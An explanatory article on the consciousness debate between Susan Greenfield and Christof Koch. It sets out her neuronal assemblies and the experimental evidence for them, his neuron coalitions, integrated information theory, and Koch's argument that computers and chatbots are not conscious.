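# Susan Greenfield and Christof Koch's debate on consciousness

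## When did Greenfield and Koch debate consciousness, and what did each argue?

The neuroscientists Susan Greenfield and Christof Koch argued publicly about how the brain produces consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as seeing red or feeling pain. They debated in Oxford in the summer of 2006, published a written version in *Scientific American* in October 2007, and shared a stage again in London on 10 November 2008. Koch argued that every experience depends on its own particular set of linked neurons. Greenfield argued that no neurons are special, and that consciousness depends on how many of them become active together and for how long.

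Greenfield is a British pharmacologist who became famous as a science communicator. *Susan Adele Greenfield CV* dates her doctorate to 1977 and her professorship to 1996, both at Oxford. She directed the Royal Institution, a London venue for public lectures on science, from 1998 to 2010, and became a life member of the House of Lords in 2001. Her early laboratory work centred on the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, which she suspects plays a role in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. She set out her theory of consciousness in popular books, beginning with *Journey to the Centres of the Mind* in 1995. She admitted in a profile in Science (2005) that she had never done an experiment involving consciousness.

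Koch trained as a physicist. He spent 27 years as a professor of biology and engineering at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2022), and joined the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle in 2011. He came to the study of consciousness through a 16-year collaboration with Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Most of their work concerned vision.

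Greenfield and Koch had clashed once before their first debate. In June 2005 Greenfield spoke at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, which Koch chaired at Caltech. Koch told Science that she was an excellent public speaker but that her talk had "very little science" and relied more on metaphors than on testable hypotheses. Greenfield called this unfair. She thought people were holding her to a different standard, perhaps because she was a neuroscientist and most of the other speakers were cognitive scientists. Koch is also a neuroscientist, so this does little to answer his criticism.

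### The question they shared

Both models are proposals about the neuronal correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain mechanisms that together suffice for a particular conscious experience. Neither is meant to explain why there is experience at all. Koch explained the idea of neuronal correlates at length in the last chapter of his book *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004), an imaginary interview with himself that the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science* reprinted.

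The definition requires the mechanisms to be sufficient, meaning the experience occurs whenever they operate, and minimal, meaning they include nothing the experience could occur without. A person needs working eyes to see a dog in the park, but Koch does not count activity in the eye as part of the correlate. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light receptors. Koch pointed out that if seeing simply mirrored activity in the eye, everyone would see a grey disk of nothingness there.

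Koch did not think that finding the correlates would solve the whole mystery. He hoped it would help as the double helix had helped genetics, where the molecule's shape immediately suggested how cells copy it. He and Crick had put the philosophical debate aside for this reason, and he explained their decision the same way years later in Scientific American's *What Is Consciousness?*, using a toothache as the example.

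By the late 1990s there were many candidates for the correlate. The philosopher David Chalmers collected them in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, and his list includes both future debaters. Greenfield's entry is "neuronal gestalts in an epicenter", an early name for her assemblies. Crick and Koch's is a class of neurons in the visual cortex that send their output to the front of the brain. So when Greenfield and Koch first debated the question, they had already differed for about a decade over whether the correlate was a whole pattern of activity or an identified kind of cell.

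### The three exchanges

The evidence for the Oxford debate comes from blogs. Bownds (2007), in *A Consciousness Debate*, introduced the *Scientific American* article as a written version of a debate the pair held at Oxford University in the summer of 2006. Another post from October 2007, Man Without Qualities' *The Greenfield-Koch Debate*, pointed readers to a 75-minute video on the website of the Mind Science Foundation, a private non-profit in San Antonio, Texas, that funds consciousness research. The blogger found the debate somewhat hurried and thought the format vulgarised the topic. Neither post gives the exact date, the chair or the funder. Hosting the video suggests that the foundation had some part in the event, but does not establish that it was the funder.

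The available evidence does not place the debate at a consciousness conference held in Oxford that same summer. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness' *10th Gathering* (2006) ran from 23 to 26 June at St Anne's College, with the Mind Science Foundation among its sponsors. Koch taught a tutorial there on attention and consciousness with Nao Tsuchiya, and gave a talk in a symposium for recent winners of the foundation's research award. The schedule includes neither a debate nor a talk by Greenfield, and Pepperell (2006), who attended, does not mention a debate in the review *Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness 10th Annual Conference*.

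"How Does Consciousness Happen?", the written exchange, appeared in the October 2007 issue of *Scientific American*. Greenfield lists it among her publications as an eight-page article with Koch as first author. It is the most reliable record of the debate because both scientists put their names to it.

The London debate took place at the Royal Institution, which Greenfield then directed. According to the Lecture List's *The brain, consciousness and controversies* (2008), it was to start at seven in the evening and last 90 minutes, with Joseph Dial of the Mind Science Foundation in the chair and support from the John Templeton Foundation. The speakers were to summarise the biology of consciousness, admit the limits of present knowledge, describe current experiments in people and animals, and then present two approaches on which they "fundamentally disagree". The Oxford Martin School's *The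 Brain, Consciousness and Controversies* (2008) adds that a crew would film the evening for a pilot programme. Both pages are advertisements, so they are good evidence only for the arrangements, not for what Greenfield and Koch said.

The organisers of the 2005 Caltech meeting thanked Dial and his foundation for making it possible to invite so many speakers, according to the programme, which the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (2021) later posted. Science reported that the US-based Templeton Foundation had given $2 million before 2008 to start Greenfield's Oxford Centre for the Science of Mind, and that one of the centre's aims was to test her theory.

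The John Templeton Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation are different charities. The latter began funding experimental contests between theories of consciousness in about 2018, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). There is no known record of a 2016 debate between Greenfield and Koch funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Greenfield's CV includes the 2007 article but no such debate, which is weak evidence because she does not list her talks there.

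### Koch's coalitions

In the 2007 exchange, as Bownds reproduced it, Koch linked each experience to a coalition of pyramidal neurons, the large cells that carry signals from one part of the cortex to another. In his model, each coalition connects the front of the cortex with the back and has its own distinctive pattern of firing, and a different stimulus activates a different coalition.

In the chapter in Engineering & Science, Koch described coalitions of neurons that compete for dominance, each representing one possible percept. He placed the important coalitions for vision in and around the inferior temporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain involved in recognising objects. Cells further forward, in the frontal and cingulate cortices, send signals back to them. This reverberating feedback lets one coalition beat the others.

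Koch and Crick had argued in 1995 that a major function of consciousness is to plan for situations that reflexes cannot handle. Planning takes place in the frontal lobes, so they reasoned that the neural correlate of consciousness must have direct access to those lobes. In monkeys, no neuron in the primary visual cortex (the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes) sends its output to the front of the brain. Koch and Crick concluded that activity in the primary visual cortex is not sufficient for seeing, though it may be necessary.

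The anatomy in this argument is solid, but the argument depends mostly on its first premise, that experience exists to help with planning. If that premise is false, the missing connection is not evidence about where experience arises. Koch conceded that he could not explain why planning should go along with feelings.

According to Pepperell, Koch supported his case for specific neurons at the June 2006 conference with recordings from fine electrodes in human subjects. One cell responded consistently to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, whatever she was wearing, and also to her written name. Another responded to Jennifer Aniston, but not when she appeared with Brad Pitt. These results show that single cells can be highly selective, but not that the firing of such a cell is what makes someone experience seeing Halle Berry, as opposed to recognising or remembering her.

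No one had observed a whole coalition of neurons either, as Koch acknowledged in 2004. Electrodes could then track only about a hundred of the billions of neurons in the cortex, and he wanted to track ten thousand or a hundred thousand. He compared this to forecasting a presidential election from the everyday conversations of two or three people. He also still considered it an open question whether the neural correlate of consciousness involves special types of cell.

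### Greenfield's assemblies

Greenfield started from the idea that consciousness varies continuously in degree, rather than being simply present or absent. In her theory, the degree at any moment depends on the size of a neuronal assembly, her term for a large group of neurons that become active together for less than a second and then disband (Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Baroness Susan Greenfield*, 2008). Her favourite image was a stone dropped into a pond. A trigger activates a first group of cells, and activity ripples outwards through the neurons associated with them. A person is more conscious when the ripples spread wider.

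In the version that Bownds reproduced, neurons across the brain fire in synchrony and dominate until a second stimulus triggers a different assembly. Assemblies form and break up from moment to moment, taking in feedback from the body. An illustration showed one in a rat's brain forming, peaking and decaying within 0.35 seconds of an electrical pulse to the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

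Greenfield gave a fuller defence in a conference lecture in Hong Kong in June 2009, summarised in *Six Keynote Papers on Consciousness with some Comments on their Social Implications* (Whitehead, 2010). She put the size of an assembly at more than 10 million cells, and argued for studying the brain at this level rather than at the level of gross anatomy or single neurons. She also criticised the field's reliance on brain scanners, which she said cannot distinguish events less than three seconds apart. An assembly that lasts a third of a second could form and disappear eight or nine times in that interval, and the scanner would blur these events together. Her alternative was to film slices of brain tissue stained with voltage-sensitive dyes.

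Whitehead was impressed by the films but doubted that assemblies are sufficient for consciousness. Assemblies presumably accompany unconscious processing too, and a slice of rat brain in a dish is unlikely to be conscious in the way a person is. This is a serious problem for a proposed correlate, which by definition must be sufficient for consciousness. Greenfield could reply that small assemblies bring only negligible consciousness, but she would then need to say how large an assembly must be to amount to an experience, and give an independent reason for that threshold.

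### Seeing a dog on each model

The *Scientific American* exchange opened with the question of what happens in your brain when you see a dog.

In Koch's model, signals from her eyes pass through the primary visual cortex, which does not contribute directly to the experience, to higher visual areas. There, one coalition of neurons represents the dog, another represents the owner, and the two compete. If she is attending to the dog, its coalition wins, feedback from the front of the brain sustains it, and she sees the dog. When she looks up at the owner, other neurons take over. If the dog's coalition were disabled, she would no longer consciously see the dog, even with her eyes and primary visual cortex working normally. Meanwhile, what Koch and Crick called zombie systems, fast and well-rehearsed routines that run without experience, would keep her legs walking.

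In Greenfield's model, the sight of the dog acts like a stone thrown into a pond. It excites a group of cells, which recruit others into an assembly through connections built up by the woman's past experience. If a dog once bit her, the activity might spread widely, and signals from her quickening heart would also feed into the assembly. If she is half asleep on a bench, the activity might hardly spread, and she would be only dimly aware of the dog. When a bicycle bell rings, a new assembly forms and she is no longer aware of the dog. The first assembly did not need to include a "dog" cell or pyramidal cells from any particular layer.

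Greenfield and Koch disagree about the body's role. In the same year as the London evening, Tononi and Koch (2008) argued that consciousness does not depend on continuing exchange with the world and the body, since people imagine things that are not there and have vivid dreams while almost cut off from their surroundings. Giulio Tononi is the author of integrated information theory, which Koch later took up. Greenfield's model is compatible with this argument if a trigger can come from inside the brain, but bodily feedback then looks more like an influence on experience than a requirement for it.

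### Which neurons, or how many

Greenfield and Koch disagreed in large part because they were trying to explain different things. Koch wanted to know why an experience is of a dog rather than a bell, while Greenfield wanted to know why a person is more conscious at some moments than at others.

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as one stares at it. Koch recommended such figures for tracking the neural correlates of consciousness. Both orientations are about equally vivid, so the size of the active neural assembly would be little help in telling them apart, but a change in which neurons are firing would distinguish them. Assembly size is more useful for explaining the effects of drowsiness. A sleepy person and an alert one may look at the same dog, and a difference in assembly size is a natural explanation for how their experiences differ.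 Saying only that a coalition of neurons representing the dog is active doesn't account for that difference.

Greenfield and Koch disagreed about synchrony less than the 2007 summaries might suggest. In 1990 Crick and Koch had proposed that rhythmic firing at about 40 cycles a second was a signature of consciousness. By 2004 Koch no longer claimed that this rhythm was necessary, but he thought synchronized firing probably helped a coalition of neurons win out over rival coalitions. Greenfield also describes the neurons in her assemblies as firing in synchrony.

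Bownds thought a blend of the two models might come closest to the truth, but his post does not explain how it would work. An obvious way to combine them is for the identity of the active neurons to determine what the experience is of, and for their number and persistence to determine how intense it is. One of his readers commented that people seemed to disagree about the neuronal correlates of consciousness far more than their claims justified.

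Combining the two theories has some merit, but Greenfield would have to concede more than Koch. Koch could accept the combination by adding a measure of size to his coalitions. Greenfield would have to accept that it matters which neurons fire, and her denial of this was the main difference between their theories.

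## What is the evidence for Greenfield's neuronal assemblies?

Neuronal assemblies certainly exist. Greenfield's group and others have filmed them in rat brains many times. The evidence that they underlie consciousness is much weaker. It comes mainly from experiments with anaesthetics, and several of the results go against her predictions.

### How an assembly forms

In *Windows on the Mind*, a set of lectures for Gresham College in London, Greenfield (1998) started from what consciousness is like. Many brain regions contribute to it, yet a person has only one conscious state at a time. Its degree increases as the brain grows, so a foetus has a little and an adult much more, and it also varies from moment to moment. A person who is conscious is always conscious of something.

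When your grandmother walks into the room, signals from your eyes activate a hub, a group of neurons that years of experience have wired together to respond to her. You are not yet conscious of her. The hub excites the neurons connected to it, these excite others, and if this assembly of active neurons grows large enough, you see her. The assembly then fades, and another forms around the next hub.

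How far the activity spreads depends on how strongly the stimulus drives the hub and on how many connections the neurons have. It also depends on chemicals such as dopamine, which some cells release over wide areas of the brain. These chemicals make neurons more responsive to the hub but do not excite them by themselves. Their levels change with arousal and the time of day, so the same sight can produce assemblies of different sizes at different times.

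Greenfield cited two experiments for the idea that awareness begins only after this spread. When Frostig and colleagues flashed a light at a frog, activity in its brain kept spreading to more cells for about half a second. Benjamin Libet pricked the skin of volunteers and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The area of cortex that handles touch responded early, but the volunteers felt nothing until about half a second had passed and the activity had spread well beyond that area. This delay fits Greenfield's theory, but it fits Koch's just as well, because activity that spreads widely also has time to reach whichever particular neurons the experience requires.

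### Three routes of spread

Badin, Fermani and Greenfield (2017), in *The Features and Functions of Neuronal Assemblies*, asked how activity could spread so far and last so long. Neurons normally communicate at synapses, junctions where one cell releases a chemical that acts on the next. In slices of rat brain that keep the connection between the thalamus and the cortex, a pulse to the thalamus reaches the cortex, one or two millimetres away, in less than 5 milliseconds. The activity then takes another 20 milliseconds to spread through the cortex. If it spread only through synapses, they argue, it should be strongest at the advancing edge, but in their films it is strongest in the centre. It also spreads two to five times further than they would expect from synapses alone.

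They therefore propose two more routes. In volume transmission, neurons release chemicals that diffuse through the space between cells and affect many neurons at once. This route is slow but reaches far. Gap junctions are pores that join neighbouring cells and let current flow directly between them. This is very fast, but the signal weakens steeply with distance. On their account, an assembly results from all three routes working together in varying proportions.

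Badin and his co-authors also suggest that electromagnetic waves carry activity from cell to cell, because assemblies slow down with distance roughly as they would if such waves carried the activity. This is weak evidence, since many processes slow down as they spread. Badin's team simulated synapses and diffusion separately and did not model all three routes together. Even a correct account of how assemblies spread would not show that they are conscious.

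### More and less conscious

If the degree of consciousness rises and falls with the size and duration of the assembly, the clearest prediction is that deeper anaesthesia goes with smaller assemblies. A Times Higher Education review of one of Greenfield's earlier books reported this as her speculation.

She places dreaming near the bottom of the scale. Without a strong outside stimulus, hubs are weak and assemblies stay small, which would explain why a dreamer can be on a beach one moment and in a house the next. In a 1999 essay, excerpted by The Mind is a Metaphor (2012), she compared dreams to pebbles thrown very gently into water and said they differ from waking consciousness only in quantity. She thinks children also have small assemblies, because their neurons have fewer connections.

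Strong emotion and fast thrills have the same effect for a different reason. During a bungee jump, sensations arrive so quickly that each assembly breaks up before it can grow. Greenfield put clinical depression at the other extreme, with large, persistent assemblies that make the outside world seem grey and remote. In *The Private Life of the Brain* (2000), she went further, claiming that emotion is both the basis of consciousness and the antagonist of mind. The philosopher A. C. Grayling complained that she asserted this without arguing for it (Grayling, in *The Private Life of the Brain by Susan A Greenfield*).

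Greenfield's 2016 book, *A Day in the Life of the Brain*, applies the theory to a whole day, from waking to dreaming. According to *Nick Haslam reviews A Day in the Life of the Brain*, the book ranks classical music, jogging and abstract thought as more conscious than rave music and fast-paced sports.

Greenfield uses "more conscious" in two senses in these rankings. When she compares a waking person with an anaesthetised one, she means more aware. She seems to mean more reflective when she compares a depressed person with a bungee jumper, since the jumper does not lack awareness. It is not obvious that one quantity could measure both. For example, she suggested that worse pain goes with a larger assembly, yet severe pain is the sort of overwhelming raw sensation that she elsewhere attributes to small ones.

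### Filming an assembly

Greenfield's group uses voltage-sensitive dye imaging to see assemblies. The researchers soak a slice of brain in a dye that lodges in the membranes of its cells. They deliver an electrical pulse lasting a tenth of a millisecond and film the slice. When the voltage across the membranes changes, the dye's fluorescence changes within about a millisecond. After a pulse directly to the cortex, the light peaks at 6 to 8 milliseconds and takes about 300 milliseconds to fall to a fifth of its peak.

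Brain scanners are too slow to capture neuronal assemblies. Electrodes are fast enough, but they do not show the shape of the activity. Scalp recordings are also fast, but they pool the signals of 10,000 to 50,000 neurons or more, according to *Optical imaging of the rat brain suggests a previously missing link* (Greenfield, Badin and colleagues, 2017). Researchers cannot use the dyes for optical imaging in people, so nobody has watched an assembly in a subject who could say what they were experiencing.

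The films also don't show quite what the theory describes. Most of the light comes from the fine branches of neurons, and much of it may reflect voltage changes too small to make a cell fire, so the brightness of a patch doesn't show how many neurons are firing. The assemblies on film are one or two millimetres across, too small to hold the tens of millions of neurons in Greenfield's definition. The 2017 review cites an estimate of 120,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. At that density, a ball of tissue two millimetres across holds about half a million neurons, a twentieth of 10 million.

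### The anaesthetic experiments

Greenfield and her co-authors present anaesthesia as a way to decide between her view and Koch's. If Koch is right that particular neurons matter, anaesthetics should work by acting on particular structures. Consistent with this, other groups have found that different anaesthetics all suppress activity in the thalamus and midbrain. If Greenfield is right, anaesthetics should share an effect on the pattern of activity.

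Collins, Mann and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of neuronal assemblies are modulated by anaesthetics but not analgesics*, compared the effects of two anaesthetics (thiopental and propofol) and two painkillers (morphine and gabapentin) on slices of hippocampus, a region important for memory, from juvenile rats. They stimulated the tissue with pairs of electrical pulses, with and without a drug. Both anaesthetics prolonged the resulting activity, for up to 500 milliseconds after the second pulse, but the painkillers did not. Electrodes in the same slices did not readily detect this difference.

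The comparison with painkillers makes this the best experiment in Greenfield's favour. Morphine increased excitation in the slices and gabapentin has a depressant action like that of the anaesthetics, yet neither prolonged the response, so a general rise or fall in excitation does not explain the result. But the anaesthetics made the assemblies last longer, whereas a theory that links longer assemblies to more consciousness predicts the opposite. Morphine had no significant effect on the assemblies in these slices, which is also hard to reconcile with Greenfield's 1998 suggestion that it makes pain matter less by changing how easily neurons join an assembly.

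Her group then anaesthetised living rats with urethane, moved a single whisker and filmed the part of the cortex that responds to it. Under light anaesthesia, activity filled the whole field of view within about 12 milliseconds, and a period of suppression followed. Under deep anaesthesia, the response was weaker, spread less widely and took longer to fade. The size of the assemblies changed as Greenfield had predicted, but the change in their duration was again opposite to her prediction. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that a prolonged response may keep the brain unresponsive or interfere with new signals. That is plausible, but it means that a longer-lasting assembly does not always bring more consciousness.

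Ghenciulescu, Pandit and colleagues, with Greenfield as senior author, tested three more drugs in *The Differential Impact of Three Different Anesthetics on Large-Scale Neuronal Activity* (2025): pentobarbital, etomidate and ketamine. They used brain slices from 14-day-old rats that covered two areas of cortex and the pathway from the thalamus, with six or seven slices for each drug in each region. They measured the total light, how far the activity spread and how long it lasted. All three drugs changed all three measures, and the effect on total light depended on the dose. Etomidate and ketamine generally reached a maximum effect, while pentobarbital, the least potent, did not appear to.

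The drugs did not change the duration of activity in the same direction, so the prolonged response seen in 2007 is not common to all anaesthetics. The authors suggest that gap junctions and volume transmission may explain the complicated time course. They had set out only to test whether the drugs differ, and said in advance that they would attach no physiological meaning to any particular pattern. They also tested no painkiller or other drug that leaves people awake, so the study cannot link the changes it found to loss of consciousness.

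Assemblies in rat brain slices are significantly larger at 14 days of age than at 35 to 40 days. Greenfield and colleagues argue that this is a real effect and that thicker insulation around the nerve fibres is unlikely to explain it. But under her theory, young brains should have smaller assemblies and less consciousness, and she has published no known reply to this conflict. Experiments at high pressure fit the theory better. High pressure can reverse anaesthesia in animals, and in slices of hippocampus at 32 atmospheres, activity was stronger and spread further than at normal pressure. The match is loose, however, because the reversal usually occurs between 50 and 150 atmospheres.

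### From slices to experience

Badin and his co-authors described their arguments for linking assemblies to consciousness as "relatively weak" individually, but thought that together they hinted at a link. Most of the data come from brain slices, so Whitehead's doubt about whether a slice is conscious applies to them. Greenfield replies that careful slicing preserves the important pathways, and that experiments in slices and in living animals complement each other. But slices lose most of the widely released chemicals that, in her theory, control the size of an assembly.

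Greenfield also concedes that assemblies in the hippocampus may be "necessary but not sufficient" for consciousness. It is doubtful that they are even necessary, since people who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have severe amnesia but remain conscious. She later proposed that the correlate of consciousness is many assemblies across the brain, which combine over 250 to 300 milliseconds, rather than a single assembly.

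This proposal would also help with a problem of timing. For about 270 milliseconds, the brain's electrical response is the same whether people see a stimulus or miss it. By then a single assembly has nearly faded, so if its size alone set the degree of consciousness, awareness should have peaked much earlier. Greenfield answers that activity contributes to consciousness only when it is sustained. Nobody has yet measured the combined state she proposes.

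Anaesthetics change many things besides assemblies. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008), in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, attributed unconsciousness to a breakdown of communication within the cortex. *General Anesthetic Conditions Induce Network Synchrony and Disrupt Sensory Processing*, a study of mice, found that a high dose of isoflurane made local networks more synchronous and disrupted the areas that process signals from the whiskers. Greenfield answers that drugs with different effects on synapses had the same effect on assemblies. This was a fair reply in 2007, but the 2025 results weaken it. She also assumes that anaesthetics abolish consciousness by definition. Kordas (2026) disputes this in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, arguing that a patient who does not respond may still be having experiences, particularly under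 ketamine.

Epileptic seizures are harder for Greenfield to explain. Tononi pointed out to The New York Times (2010) that people can lose consciousness in a seizure even though their brain waves become more synchronised. He was criticising theories based on synchrony, but a seizure that spreads across the brain also recruits an enormous number of neurons. Greenfield and colleagues mention seizures as a problem for the idea that unconsciousness comes from suppressed activity, but they do not explain why so much activity fails to produce a high degree of consciousness.

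The size of an assembly also cannot explain why seeing differs from hearing. Greenfield's reply draws on an experiment with slices of visual and auditory cortex. Assemblies in the two areas behaved alike for the first 200 milliseconds after stimulation. But between 250 and 300 milliseconds, activity in the visual cortex concentrated in the deeper layers, near the electrode, while activity in the auditory cortex moved towards the surface. Greenfield suggests that this may help to explain why the two senses feel different. However, the slices received only electrical pulses, so nothing was seen or heard. The assemblies differed in which layers stayed active, and therefore in which neurons took part, but not significantly in area.

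## How did Koch come to integrated information theory, and what do the two views say about machines?

In the 2007 exchange, Koch attributed each experience to a particular coalition of neurons firing together. By mid-2008 he was arguing for integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts, taken together, have causal power over the system itself. IIT applies to any physical system, so Koch drew definite conclusions about machines from it.

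### From coalitions to a general theory

Five months before the Royal Institution evening, Koch and Tononi (2008) asked in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* what consciousness does not require. They went through the things people associate with consciousness and looked for conscious people who lack each one. Their examples included dreamers, people with severe amnesia, and people with damage to the front of the brain, who may show little emotion, even about their own condition, yet still see and hear much as others do.

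That last example counts against Greenfield's claim that emotion is the basis of consciousness. It is also hard to reconcile with Koch's earlier work, which treated the frontal lobes as essential. Koch and Tononi later cited brain-imaging evidence that people can be vividly conscious while the front of the cortex is relatively inactive.

By 2016 Koch thought consciousness was most likely located in the back of the cortex together with parts of the front. In a recent interview with Tubali, in *The inner life we're trading away*, he placed experience towards the back and the systems responsible for intelligent behaviour further forward. IIT requires only that consciousness arise wherever integrated causal power is greatest, but Koch and Tononi expect that power to be high in the dense, grid-like connections at the back of the cortex.

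Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, explained why they wanted a theory as well as a list of correlates. A correlate found in healthy adults doesn't settle whether a newborn, a bee, a computer or a small island of working cortex in a badly injured brain feels anything. It also doesn't explain why the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, seems to contribute nothing to consciousness even though it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose nearly all of their cerebellum slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they do not complain of being less conscious.

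In 2004 Koch hoped that finding the neural correlates of consciousness would lead to an explanation of it. With IIT he instead started from experience and worked towards the brain.

### From experience to physical systems

Tononi begins with five axioms, which are properties he takes to be true of every possible experience. From each axiom he derives a postulate, a requirement that any conscious physical system must meet.

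| Property of every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic existence: it exists for the person who has it, whether or not anyone else observes it | The system must be able to affect itself |
| Composition: it has parts, such as a book, a colour and a blue book | Elements of the system must have causal power within it, both alone and in combination |
| Information: it is one specific way, and so differs from countless other experiences | The system's present state must make particular past and future states more or less likely |
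| Integration: it is unified, so that reading "HONEYMOON" is more than seeing "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the right | Every way of cutting the system in two must change its causal structure |
| Exclusion: it has definite contents and flows at a definite speed | Where sets of elements overlap, only the set with the most integrated causal power is conscious |

Phi is IIT's measure of how much a system's causal power exceeds that of its separate parts. To calculate it, one would cut the system in every possible way and measure how much the least disruptive cut changes the causal structure. If some cut changes nothing, phi is zero and the system has no experience of its own. Phi gives the amount of consciousness, and the form of the causal structure determines what the experience is like.

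IIT therefore addresses both what an experience is of and how conscious a person is, the two questions that had divided the debaters. It also changes the role of Koch's specific neurons. When Tononi and Koch returned to his example of Jennifer Aniston in 2015, they argued that the silent neurons contribute as well. Seeing her involves not seeing a book or a square, and the neurons that would have fired for those things help make the experience what it is.

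The step from axioms to postulates is the weakest part of the theory. Tononi and Koch left open whether the five axioms are complete, and acknowledged that nobody had proved that the axioms lead to these postulates and no others. Someone could agree that experience is unified and still think the unity lies in what a brain computes rather than in the causal structure of its tissue. The theory's conclusions about machines depend on rejecting that view.

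### A circuit of two units

A circuit of two units shows what Tononi means by integration. Each unit is either on or off, so the pair has four possible states. If all four were equally likely a moment ago, knowing which one occurred provides 2 bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. For this example, we can use a measure much simpler than IIT's phi. We take the information that the pair's present state carries about its past and subtract the information that each unit carries about its own past.

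Suppose each unit copies the other's last state. If A is now on and B is off, then A was off and B was on. The pair's present state identifies its last state exactly, so the whole carries 2 bits. But A's present state depends only on B's last state, so it carries no information about A's own, and likewise for B. The measure is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2.

If each unit instead copies itself, the pair still carries 2 bits about its past, but A carries one and B the other. The measure is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. The units are not connected, so separating them would change nothing.

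Koch and Tononi made the same point with a digital camera. A sensor with a million on-off light detectors can register 2 to the power of 1,000,000 patterns, enough for every frame of every film. Yet each detector works independently of the rest, so the sensor is a million tiny systems rather than one large one.

The subtraction follows Tononi's definition: the information a system generates "above and beyond the information generated by its parts". *The Problem with Phi*, a 2015 critique, quotes this definition and says it has stayed the same while the mathematics has changed with every version of the theory.

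A third circuit shows why the simple measure is not phi. In this circuit, A copies B, and B takes a random state from outside. A's present state reveals B's past state, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about its past, while neither unit carries any about its own. The simple measure is therefore 1, but phi is zero, because A never affects B, and IIT requires every part of a conscious system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. The full phi calculation also covers future states and compares whole causal structures, and nobody can carry it out for a brain.

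### Assemblies and phi

There is no known record of Greenfield and Koch debating IIT. The comparison that follows is between their published writings up to 2016.

In both theories, consciousness comes in degrees. This was Greenfield's main theme in 2007, but not Koch's. By 2015 Tononi and Koch, much like Greenfield, were describing experience as growing richer between infancy and adulthood and fading with drowsiness or alcohol. Koch had also moved closer to her view on special neurons, since IIT gives no type of neuron, including pyramidal cells, a privileged role.

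Greenfield measures the degree of consciousness by the size and duration of an assembly of neurons, while IIT measures it by causal structure. The cerebellum favours IIT here. It has most of the brain's neurons, but they form small modules that work largely independently, so its phi should be low. Greenfield could reply that the cerebellum does not form the right kind of assembly, but she would then have to define the right kind, probably by how the neurons connect.

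The two theories conflict most sharply over a nearly silent brain. Tononi and Koch predict that a cortex could support experience even if most of its pyramidal cells were nearly silent, as long as the cells could still fire. Some meditators may approach this state. If a drug prevented the same silent cells from firing, they would no longer contribute to experience, even though their activity would look exactly the same. On Greenfield's theory, a nearly silent cortex has no large assembly and so should have very little consciousness.

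Epileptic seizures are a problem for Greenfield but easier for IIT to explain. The neurons that fire in a generalised seizure interact in such a stereotyped way that the brain has few distinct states available. Tononi and Koch count experiments with magnetic pulses as support for IIT. In a conscious person, a pulse to the cortex sets off a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place. When consciousness fades, the response either stays local, as Greenfield would expect, or spreads widely in a uniform pattern, which the size of an assembly does not explain. These results support IIT only indirectly, because the researchers measured how complex the response was, not phi, and other theories that emphasise communication within the cortex could predict the same thing.

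IIT also allows for sudden changes that would be surprising on Greenfield's theory. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if a surgeon could gradually weaken these fibres, one mind would abruptly become two when the phi of the whole brain fell below the phi of each half. On Greenfield's theory, an assembly that loses connections should simply shrink.

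### Koch on computers and chatbots

In 2008 Koch and Tononi saw no reason in principle why a machine could not be conscious. They doubted, for practical reasons, that simulating a brain would work any time soon. Scientists had mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986 but still had no working model of its nervous system.

They also proposed a test in which someone shows the machine a picture and asks what is going on. For example, the picture could be a frame from the film *Repo Man* in which a man points a gun at another man in front of shelves of bottles. A conscious machine should say that it is a robbery, probably in a liquor store. To count as being as conscious as a person, it would have to interpret any scene as well as a person does. No program came close at the time, but chatbots now describe such pictures routinely.

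By 2015 Tononi and Koch had concluded that no test of behaviour could be sufficient to establish consciousness. They changed their position years before chatbots became popular, so it was not a response to them. The conclusion follows from the theory's postulates. If consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, then what matters in a computer is the hardware, because a program determines which transistors switch on and off but does not rewire the chip.

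A neuron in the cortex exchanges signals with tens of thousands of others, whereas a transistor sends its output to only a handful. Tononi and Koch therefore expect a computer to break up into many small systems, each with very low phi. They illustrated this with a toy network in which five small groups each have a phi of 0.19, while the network as a whole has only 0.03. The exclusion postulate then implies that each group is slightly conscious and the whole network is not. A conventional computer would divide in the same way on an enormous scale, even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain.

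This is an estimate, since nobody has calculated phi for a working computer. Tononi and Koch wrote only that they "suspect" a computer would break up in this way. But if they are right about the wiring, the conclusion holds whatever program the computer runs.

Koch applied this to chatbots in Scientific American's *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?* (2025). He expects machines to eventually do anything people can do, but thinks that being OpenAI's o3 model will never feel like anything. He argues that intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about being. His main argument is an analogy with a computer simulation of a black hole, which does not suck the astrophysicist into the laptop because simulated gravity has no pull. In the same way, he thinks, simulated causal power is not causal power. He is deeply sceptical about uploading minds to computers for the same reason, as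 he told Nautilus in *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024).

The black hole analogy assumes the point in dispute, which is whether consciousness carries over to a simulation. Some properties do carry over. A simulated calculator really does add, even though simulated rain is not wet. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain, think that consciousness is more like adding. Koch acknowledges that, on their view, a computer with the right kind of workspace would be conscious.

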